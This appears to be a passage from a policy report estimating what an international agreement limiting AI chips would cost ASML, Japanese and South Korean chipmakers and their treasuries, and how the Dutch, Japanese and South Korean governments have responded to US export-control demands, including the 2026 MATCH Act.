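One could object that none of this gives the government a stake in a particular firm. The K-Chips Act doesn't name Samsung or SK hynix. Any company that buys eligible equipment can claim the credit, small firms get a higher rate, and the category of strategic technologies also includes batteries, vaccines, displays and AI. The government plans to extend the credit to power semiconductors, the chips that control electric current, according to Samil PwC's *Korean Tax Update* (2026). The law also doesn't oblige the state to rescue any firm or entitle the state to a share of profits beyond ordinary tax.

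This is a fair description of the law, but the money is much more concentrated than the wording suggests. The credit is proportional to investment, and Samsung and SK hynix make most of the investment in Korean chip plants. They probably receive most of the benefit, even though smaller firms get a 30 percent credit. A supplier that bought 100 billion won of equipment would earn a credit of 30 billion won, while the estimate for Samsung implies a credit more than 250 times as large.

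The objection is stronger when applied to each firm separately. If Samsung lost memory orders to SK hynix, as it did when SK hynix took the lead in HBM, the treasury could collect much of the lost tax from SK hynix. In the first half of 2026 SK hynix paid nearly twice as much corporate tax as Samsung, and total revenue still rose. The government therefore has less reason to protect either firm from the other than Japan has to protect Rapidus. But a limit on AI chips would reduce demand for both firms' memory, and no third Korean company could make up the loss.

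## What an AI agreement would cost the firms and the treasuries

An AI agreement would cost these firms most if it limited the world's output of AI chips. A ban on sales to non-parties would cost them much less, and the amount would depend on whether China joined. ASML could lose a tenth or more of its revenue if China stayed out, but would lose almost nothing and might gain if China joined.

The table gives estimated yearly losses compared with today's trade. Bank analysts produced the 10–15 percent figure for ASML. The other figures are rough calculations, with the assumptions explained below.

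| Restriction | ASML | Rapidus | TSMC in Kumamoto | Samsung and SK hynix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-party sales ban, China in | Almost nothing; possible gain | Nothing | Nothing | Almost nothing; possible gain |
| Non-party sales ban, China out | 10–15% of revenue, before sales to other buyers | Nothing yet | Little | Some Chinese sales, and new machines for their factories in China |
| Machine licensing | About 0.5% of revenue per EUV machine refused | Possibly its next generation of chips | Delay to the second factory | Delay to new factories |
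| Cap on AI chips | About 36% of revenue if orders for new machines halved | Much of its first target market | Little, if it switched to phone chips | Growth in HBM, and lower prices for other memory |
| Halt to AI chips | At least as much as under a cap | Nearly all of its first target market | Up to $1.4 billion in sales | All HBM for AI: perhaps 30% of SK hynix's revenue, under 10% of Samsung's |

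### How much ASML sells to China

Press reports disagree widely about China's share of ASML's revenue. *JP Morgan analysts say US law will cut ASML revenue by 10%* (Pascoe, 2026) puts it at around half, which is far too high. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) gives 33 percent of ASML's 2025 revenue of €32.7 billion, and Investing.com's *What is MATCH Act and what it means for ASML?* gives about 29 percent.

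The last two figures probably measure different things. ASML's quarterly results give China's share of machine sales, which leaves out servicing. The company sold about €24.5 billion of machines in 2025. A third of that, plus roughly €1 billion for servicing in China, comes to about 28 percent of total revenue.

China's share has since fallen. ASML expects it to be about 20 percent in 2026 (Zhang, *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*, 2026), though it was 23 percent in the third quarter (凤凰网, *23%营收来自中国！阿斯麦反对DUV禁令*, 2026). ASML forecasts total revenue of €44–45 billion for the year (金融界, *阿斯麦三季度净销售额116.62亿欧元创新高，连续第三个季度上调全年营收展望*, 2026), so China should bring in about €8.9 billion.

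That is only slightly less than in 2025, although ASML (2025) had expected its Chinese sales to decline significantly. China's share shrank mainly because customers elsewhere bought much more.

### If China stays out

If China stayed out of the treaty, a ban on sales to non-parties would look like a stricter version of today's export controls. ASML has never shipped an EUV machine to China, and it needs a Dutch licence to sell immersion DUV machines there. Immersion machines, the most advanced DUV type, print through a thin layer of water. The MATCH Act, a US bill from April 2026, would press allies to ban all sales of these machines to China and to end the servicing of those already there. Estimates of what the bill would cost ASML are therefore the best available guide to what a treaty ban would cost.

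The most widely quoted estimate is that ASML would lose 14–15 percent of its revenue and 16–17 percent of its operating income. IO+ attributes the estimate to ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, and describes it as the cost of a full servicing ban. Investing.com and 虎嗅网's *美方欲切断在华DUV维保，荷兰：美国不是ASML的老板* (2026) attribute it to Bank of America and describe it as the cost of banning both immersion sales and servicing.

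The second version is much more plausible. In *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), IO+ itself puts the usual estimate of ASML's service revenue in China at $1–1.5 billion, or about 2 to 3 percent of its 2026 sales, so losing all of it could not cut revenue by 14 percent.

JPMorgan's estimate is lower. Its analysts expect the bill to cut revenue by about 10 percent and earnings per share by about 12 percent. Nieuws.nl's *Analisten* (2026) gives 2028 as the year for the revenue figure. The two banks may disagree less than they seem to. Bank of America's figure is about half of China's 29 percent share in 2025, and JPMorgan's 10 percent is half of the 20 percent share expected for 2026.

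ASML would keep some Chinese business under either estimate, because it could still sell older machines. But a chip factory needs several types of machine, so a customer that cannot get immersion machines may also buy fewer of the simpler ones. In JPMorgan's worst case, Chinese demand for less advanced equipment falls by about a third. IO+ mentions a possible loss of up to $9 billion, nearly all of ASML's sales in China.

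A treaty might be milder than the MATCH Act. The MIRI draft does not mention servicing, and China has about 343 of ASML's immersion machines to maintain. The MATCH Act defines servicing broadly, to include remote support, software updates, calibration and training. If a treaty did not restrict these services, ASML would keep most of its service revenue. If the MATCH Act became law first, a treaty ban would cost ASML little more, because the company would already have lost the sales.

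Samsung and SK hynix have large memory factories in China, and a ban would stop them from sending new machines there. They could keep selling ordinary memory to Chinese customers if the South Korean government authorised it. US controls have restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to China since December 2024, so a treaty would take away less HBM business than it would without those controls.

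In Japan, Tokyo Electron would lose more than Rapidus or TSMC's Kumamoto factories. It earned about 40 percent of its revenue in China in the year to March 2025, a larger share than ASML's.

### If China joins

If China joined the agreement, the ban on sales to non-parties would not affect ASML's business there. The countries still outside would buy few advanced machines, since hardly any of them make advanced chips.

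Under an agreement, ASML might even sell more to China than it does now. The United States restricts these sales because it fears what China would do with the chips. If inspectors were watching Chinese factories, that fear might weaken, and ASML could perhaps sell EUV machines there for the first time. Selling ten a year, at a little over €200 million each, would add about 5 percent to its 2026 revenue.

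This gain is far from certain. Under the draft, the United States and China must both consent to every transfer of a chipmaking machine, and the Netherlands and the United States could keep their own export controls. ASML could also probably sell every EUV machine it can make to other buyers for the next few years. ASML (2026) put its capacity for standard EUV machines at around 65 for the year and planned to add 30 percent for 2027, but customers want more.

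Machine licensing might cost ASML little at first, because if the Executive Council refused a sale to Samsung, ASML could offer the machine to another approved buyer. Samsung would be left with an unfinished factory. Rapidus would be in the worst position, because it has only one site and needs new machines for each generation of chips.

### A cap on AI chips

An agreement that includes China would probably limit AI chips, since that is the purpose of the MIRI draft. Unlike a sales ban, a cap would hurt foundries and memory makers first. They would lose orders as soon as it took effect, and toolmakers would lose theirs later, when chipmakers cancelled new factories.

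SK hynix depends on AI chips more than Samsung does. It reported that HBM made up more than 40 percent of its DRAM revenue in the last quarter of 2024. DRAM was about three-quarters of its sales, so HBM was around 30 percent of the total. That share has probably fallen since, because the price of ordinary memory rose steeply in 2026. Samsung sold less HBM and also makes phones and televisions, so HBM is probably less than a tenth of its revenue.

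These shares understate how much the two firms could lose. Micron has estimated that HBM takes about three times as much wafer area as the same amount of ordinary DRAM. If memory makers moved their HBM lines back to ordinary DRAM, its supply would rise sharply and its price would fall. AI data centres also buy ordinary memory. A halt to AI chips could therefore reduce profits on memory for phones and laptops, which no treaty would restrict.

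A cap set at or above current output would cost much less. The firms would keep today's HBM sales but lose the growth they are building factories for.

Scarcity could raise the price of AI chips, but the memory makers might not benefit. If the cap applied to finished processors, whoever had permission to make them, most likely Nvidia or TSMC, could charge more. SK hynix, Samsung and Micron would be competing to supply memory for fewer processors from factories with spare capacity, which usually pushes prices down. They would do better if the Executive Council gave each of them a quota for HBM.

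The Kumamoto factories have much less at stake, since only the second could make AI processors. At 6,000 wafers a month and about $20,000 a wafer, a common estimate for this generation of chips, that factory would earn $1.4 billion a year. TSMC would lose all of that only if the factory made nothing but AI chips and could not switch to phone chips, which is unlikely. Rapidus would find it harder to switch, because it wants its first orders from AI chip designers.

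A cap would hurt ASML later but perhaps more severely, because chipmakers buy most of their new machines to expand. Suppose a chipmaker has 100 lithography machines, replaces 5 a year and buys another 20 to increase its output. If a cap stopped it from expanding, its orders would fall from 25 machines a year to 5, a drop of 80 percent, even though its chip production stayed the same.

The real fall would be smaller, because chipmakers also need ASML's machines for phones, cars and ordinary computers. Nobody outside the industry knows how many of the machines now on order are for AI. In the first three quarters of 2026, about 71 percent of ASML's revenue came from machines and the rest from servicing and upgrades, according to ASML's reports and 金融界's *ASML三季度净销售额创单季新高，部分客户就2029至2030年设备采购表达意向* (2026). If orders for new machines halved, for example, total revenue would fall by about 36 percent.

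### From lost profit to lost tax

The Dutch treasury's loss would depend on ASML's profit and tax rate. The company expects a gross margin of about 56 percent on its 2026 revenue, which gives a gross profit of €24.9 billion. At its mid-year rate, it spends €4.8 billion a year on research and €1.6 billion on sales and administration, which leaves an operating profit of about €18.5 billion.

ASML pays less than the full Dutch tax rate of 25.8 percent because the Netherlands taxes innovation profits at 9 percent. It expected an overall rate of 17 percent for 2025, according to Quartr's *ASML (ASML) Q3 2025 Investor Call earnings summary*. That rate includes tax the group pays abroad, so using it for the Netherlands is an approximation.

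| Estimated yearly loss (billions of euros, at 2026 sales) | Revenue | Operating profit | Tax at 17% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on sales to China, JPMorgan's percentages | 4.5 | 2.2 | 0.4 |
| Ban on sales to China, Bank of America's percentages | 6.5 | 3.1 | 0.5 |
| Cap on AI chips, orders for new machines halved | 15.9 | 8.9 | 1.5 |

The JPMorgan row assumes that operating profit falls by the same percentage as earnings per share. The cap row assumes that ASML loses its usual gross margin on each missed sale and does not cut spending on research or administration.

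Based on Bank of America's percentages, the Dutch treasury would lose less than €0.3 billion a year at the 9 percent tax rate and nearly €0.8 billion at the full rate. Some of the 17 percent goes to other governments, so the Dutch loss is probably below the figures in the table.

On Bank of America's percentages, the national government would lose €1.73 billion in tax in a little over three years, as much as it has budgeted for Project Beethoven. Under the cap, it would lose that amount in little more than one year. Beethoven's roads and houses would remain, so the government has more at stake in ASML's taxes than in the project.

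Neither loss would do much damage to Dutch public finances. The Netherlands collects more than €400 billion a year in taxes and social contributions, so even €1.5 billion is less than 0.4 percent of that.

South Korea has far more to lose. If an agreement cut the 638 trillion won in profit forecast for Samsung and SK hynix in 2026 by a tenth, and all of that profit were taxable in South Korea, the treasury would lose 11 to 16 trillion won ($8–12 billion) a year, or 1.3 to 1.9 percent of the 2027 national budget. The new Future Fund could cover such losses for about twelve years if the government had not spent the money on other things.

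Japan's loss would be small, and mostly a fall in the value of its shares. The state can lose at most the ¥250 billion it paid for its present Rapidus shares. If the second Kumamoto factory lost all its sales, Japan would lose about $0.2 billion a year in tax, assuming half of those sales would have been profit taxed at around 30 percent. Japan has promised that factory up to $4.7 billion.

### Full order books

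ASML could replace many of the sales it would lose if it were banned from selling to China. In April 2026 it expected revenue of €36–40 billion for the year, according to its first-quarter report (2026). By October the forecast was €44–45 billion. The midpoint had risen by €6.5 billion in six months, which is as much as ASML would lose in a year based on Bank of America's percentages.

*ASML weighs more capacity after a record €11.7 billion quarter* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that customers say they will want more machines than ASML plans to build in 2027 and 2028. The expected shortage extends beyond EUV machines. ASML can make about 130 immersion machines in 2026 and plans to increase that by 30 percent for 2027. If it could not ship one to Shanghai, it could probably sell it in Taiwan or South Korea. Service revenue is harder to replace because it depends on machines already in Chinese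 factories.

ASML's order books are full because of AI. An agreement that capped AI chips would reduce the demand that now makes a ban on sales to China bearable. Estimates of the MATCH Act's cost assume that the AI boom continues, so they are of little use for estimating the cost of a treaty that combined a ban with a cap.

### Chinese retaliation and Chinese machines

China could make a ban more expensive. IO+ expects it to retaliate by further limiting exports of critical raw materials to the United States and Europe. In 2026 China also adopted decrees that threaten foreign companies with heavy penalties if they break contracts to obey foreign sanctions. If the Netherlands ratified a treaty that China had rejected, ASML might have to break either Dutch or Chinese law. Retaliation could also hurt Dutch companies outside the chip industry, and none of the estimates above include those losses.

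Faster growth of Chinese toolmakers could cost ASML more in the long run. Dassen has said that the MATCH Act would help China develop competing technology faster. A state-owned company, Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group, is already leading an effort to mass-produce immersion machines, according to Sterling's *China's chip tool push shows ASML caught in US-China squeeze*. ASML might recover sales lost to a treaty if the treaty ended, but probably not sales lost to a good Chinese rival. The rival could also compete outside China. If it took 5 percent of ASML's business there, ASML would lose another €1.8 billion a year.

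ASML has an obvious interest in making this argument, and John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the US House's China committee, has a reasonable answer. He expects Beijing to use ASML's machines to build up its own industry and then push ASML out of the market. If he is right, a ban would only bring forward losses that ASML would suffer anyway, and the estimates above overstate the ban's cost over ten years.

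It is also unclear how much China needs ASML's engineers. IO+ reports that without ASML's maintenance, Chinese factories would produce fewer working chips within 12 to 18 months. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, says other technicians could take over, and ASML would then permanently lose its influence. Chinese memory makers have stockpiled enough DUV machines for three years of expansion, so ASML may already have made some of the sales that a ban would prevent.

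If China joined, the draft's limits on chip research would apply to Chinese toolmakers as much as to ASML, and Chinese chipmakers would have less reason to replace a foreign supplier they could rely on.

### What a country would save by staying out

The estimates so far compare an agreement with today's trade, but a country that refused to join would not save all of that money.

Staying out of a worldwide cap might save South Korea very little. If the United States and Taiwan joined, Nvidia and TSMC would have to make fewer AI chips and would need less high-bandwidth memory (HBM). SK hynix would lose those orders whether or not South Korea had ratified. If South Korea stayed out, it would also have trouble buying machines from ASML, Tokyo Electron and the American toolmakers, so staying out could cost it more than joining.

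The Netherlands would have a similar problem. ASML's EUV machines contain light sources from its subsidiary in San Diego and mirrors from the German firm Zeiss. If the Netherlands refused to join the agreement, and the United States and Germany joined and applied the sales ban to such parts, ASML could not build EUV machines in the Netherlands.

Staying out makes more financial sense if China also stays out. ASML could then keep €4.5–6.5 billion a year in Chinese sales that membership would forbid, and South Korean firms could sell more memory to Chinese makers of AI chips. The United States could still threaten ASML and the South Korean firms with its own export controls. Refusing to join would therefore save the governments least under a worldwide cap that included China, even though that agreement would cost the firms most.

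## How the three governments have answered demands to limit sales to China

The closest evidence for the third premise, that governments give weight to a chip firm's losses, comes from export controls. Since 2018 the United States has pressed its allies to stop selling advanced chipmaking technology to China. The Netherlands and Japan agreed to several limits that cost their firms little, and South Korea sought exemptions for its firms' factories in China. In 2026 the Dutch government began to oppose the MATCH Act, a demand that would cost much more.

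| Limit | Government's response | Cost to the firms |
|---|---|---|
| EUV machines, 2019 | The Netherlands let ASML's export licence lapse | One machine at first, about 1% of ASML's revenue |
| Advanced DUV and other machines, 2023 | The Netherlands and Japan issued their own controls | 3–4% of ASML's revenue; Japanese firms' Chinese sales rose |
| Dutch extensions, 2024 and 2025 | The Netherlands issued its own controls | Almost nothing, according to ASML |
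| US rules on factories in China, from 2022 | South Korea sought exemptions | Little lost output, but limits on upgrades |
| MATCH Act, 2026 | The Netherlands is campaigning against it | 10–15% of ASML's revenue, on bank estimates |

### EUV machines

In 2018 the Dutch government gave ASML a licence to ship an EUV machine to a Chinese customer, reportedly the foundry SMIC. American officials spent the next year urging the Dutch to stop the sale. When Prime Minister Mark Rutte visited the White House in July 2019, they gave him an intelligence report on what China might gain from the technology. The licence had expired a few weeks earlier, and the Dutch government never renewed it.

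The Dutch government did not announce a ban, and parliament did not vote. In 2019 ministers were giving up the sale of one EUV machine, which would have sold for about $150 million, and ASML had other customers waiting for EUV machines. Ministers could also have issued a licence later. The decision became more expensive as China's chip industry grew, because ASML has never been able to sell an EUV machine there.

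### The understanding of January 2023

In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of AI chips and the machines used to make advanced chips. American makers of these machines complained that they were losing sales that Dutch and Japanese competitors could still make. The US government therefore asked the Dutch and Japanese governments for similar limits.

Liesje Schreinemacher, then the Dutch trade minister, said in November 2022 that the Netherlands would not copy the American rules one for one. Two months later, the United States, the Netherlands and Japan reached an understanding in Washington. They have never published it, but the controls that followed are public.

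Japan acted first. In July 2023 it began requiring licences to export 23 types of chipmaking equipment, including lithography, etching and cleaning machines, to any country outside a list of about 40 trusted destinations, which does not include China. The Dutch rules took effect that September and covered ASML's more advanced immersion DUV machines, from the NXT:2000i model upwards.

Neither set of rules names China, and both governments presented them as their own security policy. Both governments also kept the power to grant licences. ASML kept shipping some of the restricted machines until the end of 2023 under licences it already had, though the Dutch government withdrew part of one shortly before it expired.

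Schreinemacher's first answer shows that a minister's refusal does not rule out later limits. She avoided copying the American rules exactly, but the Netherlands still accepted a limit it had seemed reluctant to adopt.

### How the Dutch controls grew

In October 2023 the United States went further and claimed authority over sales of two older ASML immersion machines, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, to Chinese factories making advanced chips. Extraterritorial rules like this one apply to foreign firms' sales, usually because their products contain or derive from the regulating country's technology. Some Dutch members of parliament asked whether the United States had any right to impose the rule.

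The Dutch government responded by requiring its own licence for the same two machines from September 2024, so ASML applied to The Hague instead of Washington. The company called this a technical change that would not affect its financial outlook. In April 2025 the government extended the requirement to some measuring and inspection equipment, and ASML again expected no extra cost.

Their own export controls also protected the Netherlands and Japan from American ones. When the United States widened its extraterritorial rules on chipmaking equipment in December 2024, it exempted both countries. South Korea, which had no comparable controls, was not exempt.

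Ministers considered ASML's interests in this period. In August 2024, after press reports of possible restrictions on servicing in China, Prime Minister Dick Schoof said the government would specifically weigh the company's economic interests against other risks. His statement is direct evidence for the third premise, though it doesn't show how much weight ministers gave those interests. A week later the government announced the September extension, which cost ASML almost nothing.

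### What the accepted limits cost

In January 2024 ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, estimated that Dutch and American restrictions would affect 10 to 15 percent of the company's Chinese sales. Based on its 2023 sales, that was between €0.7 billion and €1.1 billion, or 3 to 4 percent of its total revenue.

ASML's sales in China rose anyway:

| Year | Sales in China | Share of ASML's revenue |
|---|---|---|
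| 2022 | €2.9 billion | 14% |
| 2023 | €7.3 billion | 26% |
| 2024 | €10.2 billion | 36% |

Chinese chipmakers bought many ASML machines that the controls did not cover, partly because they feared further restrictions. Several customers elsewhere had also postponed orders, so ASML had machines available. NL Times' *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (2026) puts the company's earnings in China over three years at €27 billion.

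Japan's industry minister expected the 2023 export controls to have only a limited effect on Japanese companies. China's share of Tokyo Electron's revenue rose from about a quarter in the year before the controls took effect to more than 40 percent in the year after.

Dutch and Japanese toolmakers might have sold even more without the controls, but a government that feared for them in 2023 would have been reassured by 2024. These cases therefore show that the two governments will accept limits that cost their toolmakers little revenue. They provide hardly any evidence about whether either government would accept limits that caused large losses.

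The controls caused other problems. China began to require export licences for gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips, a few weeks after the Dutch published their rules in 2023. In 2024 Chinese officials reportedly warned Japan of severe retaliation if it tightened its controls again, and Toyota told the Japanese government that it feared losing access to critical minerals. Limits on one industry can therefore hurt another, and a government with a stake in a chip firm may face the strongest objections from carmakers.

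### South Korean factories in China

South Korea faced a different problem because its firms buy the restricted machines. Samsung makes roughly 40 percent of its flash memory, which keeps data when the power is off, in the Chinese city of Xi'an. SK hynix makes a similar share of its DRAM in Wuxi and bought a flash memory factory in Dalian from Intel. The American rules of October 2022 would have required a licence for nearly every advanced machine these factories needed.

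The South Korean government did not campaign against the rules themselves. It asked Washington to exempt the two firms, and got most of what it wanted for three years:

- In October 2022 the United States gave both firms permission to keep importing equipment for one year.
- In October 2023 it made the permission indefinite by treating the factories as "validated end users", which could receive approved equipment without separate licences. South Korea's presidential office announced the news itself.
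- In August 2025 the Trump administration withdrew that status with effect from the end of the year. It said it would license what the factories needed to keep running, but not expansion or upgrades.
- In December 2025 it approved the firms' equipment imports for 2026 in a single annual licence.

The firms can therefore still get equipment, but they depend on a new American decision each year. This has cost them little so far but could cost them a lot in the long term, because memory makers have to upgrade their equipment every few years to stay competitive, and a factory that can't be upgraded loses value long before it closes.

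This is good evidence that the South Korean government gives weight to its two largest chipmakers' losses, since it negotiated for them by name. It is weaker evidence about a treaty, because here the government could ask for an exemption, whereas in a ratification vote it would have to accept or reject the whole policy.

### What the MATCH Act would require

In all these cases allies either wrote their own controls or negotiated over American ones. The MATCH Act would give them a deadline. Members of the US House of Representatives introduced one version on 2 April 2026, and four senators from both parties introduced another on 13 April. The U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) sets out these steps:

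1. Within 60 days of the bill becoming law, the Commerce and State Departments list the chipmaking machines and Chinese factories it covers.
2. They start negotiating at once with each ally that makes such machines, to persuade it to adopt matching controls.
3. Within 150 days, they certify whether each ally has done so. They can extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if the ally is taking "concrete, verifiable steps".
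4. If diplomacy has failed and more delay would harm American security, the Commerce Department applies US controls to the ally's machines.

If Congress passed the bill in late December 2026, the deadline would fall in May 2027, or in August with the extension. The Dutch controls took effect about seven months after the understanding of January 2023.

The bill would ban sales of particular machines to anyone in China, including every immersion DUV machine and the tools that make the vertical connections in high-bandwidth memory (HBM). It would also ban sales of almost any equipment to particular Chinese companies. The second ban would cover Huawei, the foundries SMIC and Hua Hong, the memory makers CXMT and YMTC, and all Chinese toolmakers. Both bans would include servicing, so ASML could not, for example, send an engineer to SMIC or help it over the phone.

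Enforcement depends on American technology inside foreign products. US export law normally covers a foreign-made product sold to China only if controlled American parts make up more than a quarter of its value. The bill would lower that threshold to zero. It would also cover machines containing chips that were presumably designed or made with American technology, which would include practically every modern machine. According to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, the United States could fine a company that disobeyed, seize its assets or cut it off from American technology. ASML could not survive such a cutoff in its present form, because it depends on light sources from San Diego.

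An ally could avoid these rules by adopting equivalent ones. But if the Commerce Department found that the ally had later weakened them, it would have to reimpose American controls within 60 days. A Dutch government that complied would have trouble relaxing its controls later. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026) would at least expire after five years, whereas the Senate version has no end date. But the House version leaves the American administration less discretion, because it does not require a finding that delay would harm security.

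Supporters of the bill argue that voluntary coordination has left a gap. FDD Action (2026), a Washington advocacy group, says Chinese chipmakers have imported hundreds of older DUV machines from the Netherlands and Japan and used them to make advanced chips by printing each layer in several passes. It argues that without servicing, the machines Huawei relies on could become obsolete within a few years. American toolmakers already face stricter rules and also want their competitors to face them. ChinaTalk explains that Washington used to act first and give the Dutch and Japanese time to follow, but Congress now thinks they have had enough time.

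Lawmakers have already softened the bill. Karen Freifeld of Reuters reported that its House sponsor, Michael Baumgartner, offered a substitute in April after the original alarmed the industry in the United States and abroad. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion* reports that an amendment removed a blanket ban on tools that etch chips at very low temperatures. The main provisions survived. The details above come from the bills as introduced, and Congress could still change them.

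### The Dutch campaign against the bill

Dutch ministers have lobbied in Washington since the spring. The foreign trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, went there in June and told the Dutch news agency ANP that export control "works best when countries cooperate out of conviction". He also objected, according to NL Times, that the bill concerned "the core of our economy and our earning capacity", and that this was for the Netherlands to decide. That objection is the clearest evidence in the dispute for the third premise.

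A week before his visit, the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, reportedly accused ASML of getting around the existing restrictions, because one of its most advanced machines had turned up in China. ASML denied this.

The bill became much more dangerous for ASML in July, when senators prepared to add it to the annual defence bill. Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* that the defence bill would also include two other bills on chip exports to China. Congress passes a defence bill every year, so a measure attached to it can become law without a separate vote.

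The Dutch government's language hardened in November. A foreign ministry spokesperson called extraterritorial measures "unacceptable between partners" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). On 25 November the foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, repeated in Beijing that the Netherlands must make its own decisions on export controls.

Sjoerdsma appeared before parliament the next day. *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales* (Quell, 2026) reports that he said the Netherlands "will not be dictated to", that the restrictions went "far, far too far", and that ASML might be unable to do business in China at all. That last claim goes beyond the main bank estimates, which imply that ASML would keep about half of its Chinese sales.

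In the same debate Sjoerdsma called opposition to the bill "a matter of national interest" and said his first priority was to get it removed from the defence bill, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026). Xinhua is China's state news agency and has reason to publicise a quarrel between Western allies, but Dutch and American outlets report the same position.

Parliament supported him. On the day of the debate the lower house called on Congress not to pass the bill "in this form" (Nieuws.nl's *Kamer roept Amerikaans Congres op om Match Act niet aan te nemen* (2026)). That wording leaves room for a different version. The house then decided to write to Congress directly, an unusual step for a parliament (Nieuws.nl's *Tweede Kamer vraagt VS exportbeperkingen ASML te stoppen* (2026)). None of the three legislatures has come closer to a vote on restricting chipmaking machines.

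The government also tried to make the dispute a European one. Individual EU countries license exports, but the European Commission conducts the Union's trade policy and can threaten measures the Netherlands could not take alone. Sjoerdsma worked with the Commission, Germany and France, and raised the bill with EU trade ministers on 30 November. Trade commissioner Maroš Šefčovič said that day that allies should agree on controls instead of imposing them, according to Xinhua's *Le PM néerlandais critique le projet américain de nouvelles restrictions* (2026).

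In Paris on 2 December, Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the bill "extremely unwise". Beside him, President Emmanuel Macron said Europe must show solidarity when a member state comes under economic pressure (Reuters' *Dutch PM calls proposed US curbs on chipmaking exports to China* (2026)). Jetten planned to raise the matter with President Trump at the G20 summit in Miami and to appeal directly to Congress (The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes fight over MATCH Act and ASML* (2026)).

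Trump might be easier to persuade than Congress, because his administration has held back new controls and loosened some old ones, for instance by letting Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China. If the bill passes, the Dutch government intends to consider European countermeasures and to ask Washington not to enforce the law, according to *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML* (Ma, 2026), an article in China's state-run Global Times that cites Reuters. The cabinet has not said that it would refuse to comply.

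### Where the bill stands

In early December the bill was still attached to the defence bill, and Congress expected to vote mid-month. The bill was almost certain to pass as long as it stayed attached, according to Dagblad010's *Jetten haalt bij Macron uit naar VS-plan exportbeperking ASML* (2026). On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate committee responsible for the MATCH Act, signalled support for a group of bills on chip sales to China (Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026)).

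By 8 December the outlook had become less certain. IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reports that Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator, said the bill was too broad and might not make it into the defence bill, in which case Congress would return to it in 2027. It adds that Sjoerdsma was due in Washington that week for two more days of talks. Gallego still expected enough support for limits on chip technology, and a controversy over the possible smuggling of Nvidia's chips to China had strengthened the case for them.

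### Japan and South Korea

The bill would affect Japan's toolmakers too. Nikon makes immersion DUV machines, and Tokyo Electron makes many of the tools that Chinese chipmakers would lose. Tokyo Electron earns a larger share of its revenue in China than ASML does, so Japan has at least as strong a commercial reason to object. But the reported opposition comes almost entirely from the Netherlands and the EU, and the Japanese government's position is much less clear.

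There are several possible reasons for this. Japan relies on American troops for its defence, so it may prefer to bargain in private. It may share more of Washington's concern about Chinese military power. Or it may be content to let the Dutch argue, since any concession they won would probably apply to Tokyo Electron too. Japan's investment in Rapidus gives it little reason to oppose the bill, because Rapidus buys chipmaking machines and does not sell them to China.

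South Korea has less to lose from the bill. Both versions exempt existing factories in China owned by companies from outside China and the other listed countries. On a plain reading, the countrywide ban would not apply to Samsung's factory in Xi'an or SK hynix's in Wuxi and Dalian. These factories would still need their annual licences, because the bill leaves the Commerce Department's other powers intact, and new factories would not be exempt.

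The bill might even help the two South Korean memory makers. It would prevent CXMT and YMTC, their main Chinese competitors, from buying foreign equipment or having their existing machines serviced. The ban on tools for vertical connections would also make it harder for Chinese firms to produce HBM. South Korea's stake in its memory makers could therefore be a reason to welcome these restrictions, whereas the Dutch stake in ASML is a reason to oppose them.

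### Joining Pax Silica

In June 2026, while Sjoerdsma was lobbying against the bill, the Netherlands joined Pax Silica by signing its declaration. The United States set up the group in December 2025 to secure the supply chain for AI, from minerals to chips and data centres. Japan and South Korea had signed at the launch, which the Netherlands only attended.

The declaration is not binding. Its members promise to cooperate on investment and supply and to protect sensitive technology, but it doesn't require any of them to stop selling particular machines. The Dutch government could therefore join without ASML losing any orders. Joining also helped it argue in Washington that it was a willing partner and didn't need to be forced.

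Pax Silica shows that the Dutch dispute is not a general refusal to cooperate with the United States on chips. It is much weaker evidence of whether the Netherlands would accept an AI treaty, because it requires so little.

### Why the Dutch accepted some limits and resisted this one

The simplest explanation for Dutch resistance to the MATCH Act is the amount of revenue ASML could lose. The 2023 controls threatened 3 to 4 percent of ASML's revenue, while the MATCH Act threatens 10 to 15 percent, and no Dutch government has accepted a limit that large. If potential losses determine the government's response, a treaty that capped AI chips would meet even stronger resistance, because it could cost ASML more than a third of its revenue.

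Dutch ministers mostly argue from sovereignty. Since April they have consistently objected that a foreign legislature would decide what a Dutch company may sell. This is weak evidence of their motives, because sovereignty is also the better argument to use in public. Macron could promise solidarity against economic pressure far more easily than he could promise to defend ASML's sales to SMIC.

The Dutch reaction to the American rule of October 2023 suggests that sovereignty alone does not explain the response to the MATCH Act. That rule was also extraterritorial, but it affected few sales, and the Dutch government complained little and adopted a similar rule within a year. The government could also keep formal control now by adopting the bill's limits itself before the deadline, as it did in 2024. Its unwillingness to do so suggests that it objects to the limits as well as to the way Congress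 would impose them. But the 2023 rule covered two machines and the bill covers a whole industry, so ministers may reasonably see a much greater threat to sovereignty.

The United States applied pressure every time, so the presence of pressure alone cannot explain the difference, but the kind of pressure did change. Rutte received an intelligence report and a request, whereas Jetten faces a statute with a deadline and penalties. Even the earlier consent was not entirely free, since everyone knew that Washington could act alone if its allies refused.

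That leaves the government's stake, which has grown since it announced Project Beethoven in March 2024. The timing only partly fits the argument. The government extended its export controls twice after committing the money, though neither extension cost ASML much. The government has also come to depend much more on ASML for reasons other than Beethoven. The company's revenue was €11.8 billion in 2019 and should be almost four times that in 2026. A minister who worries about the country's "earning capacity" is probably thinking of taxes, jobs and exports, and would have worried about them even without Beethoven.

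The Dutch government owns no shares in ASML but has fought the bill more openly than the Japanese or South Korean government, so ownership does not seem necessary for this kind of resistance. This supports the broad definition of a stake, which counts dependence as well as shareholding.

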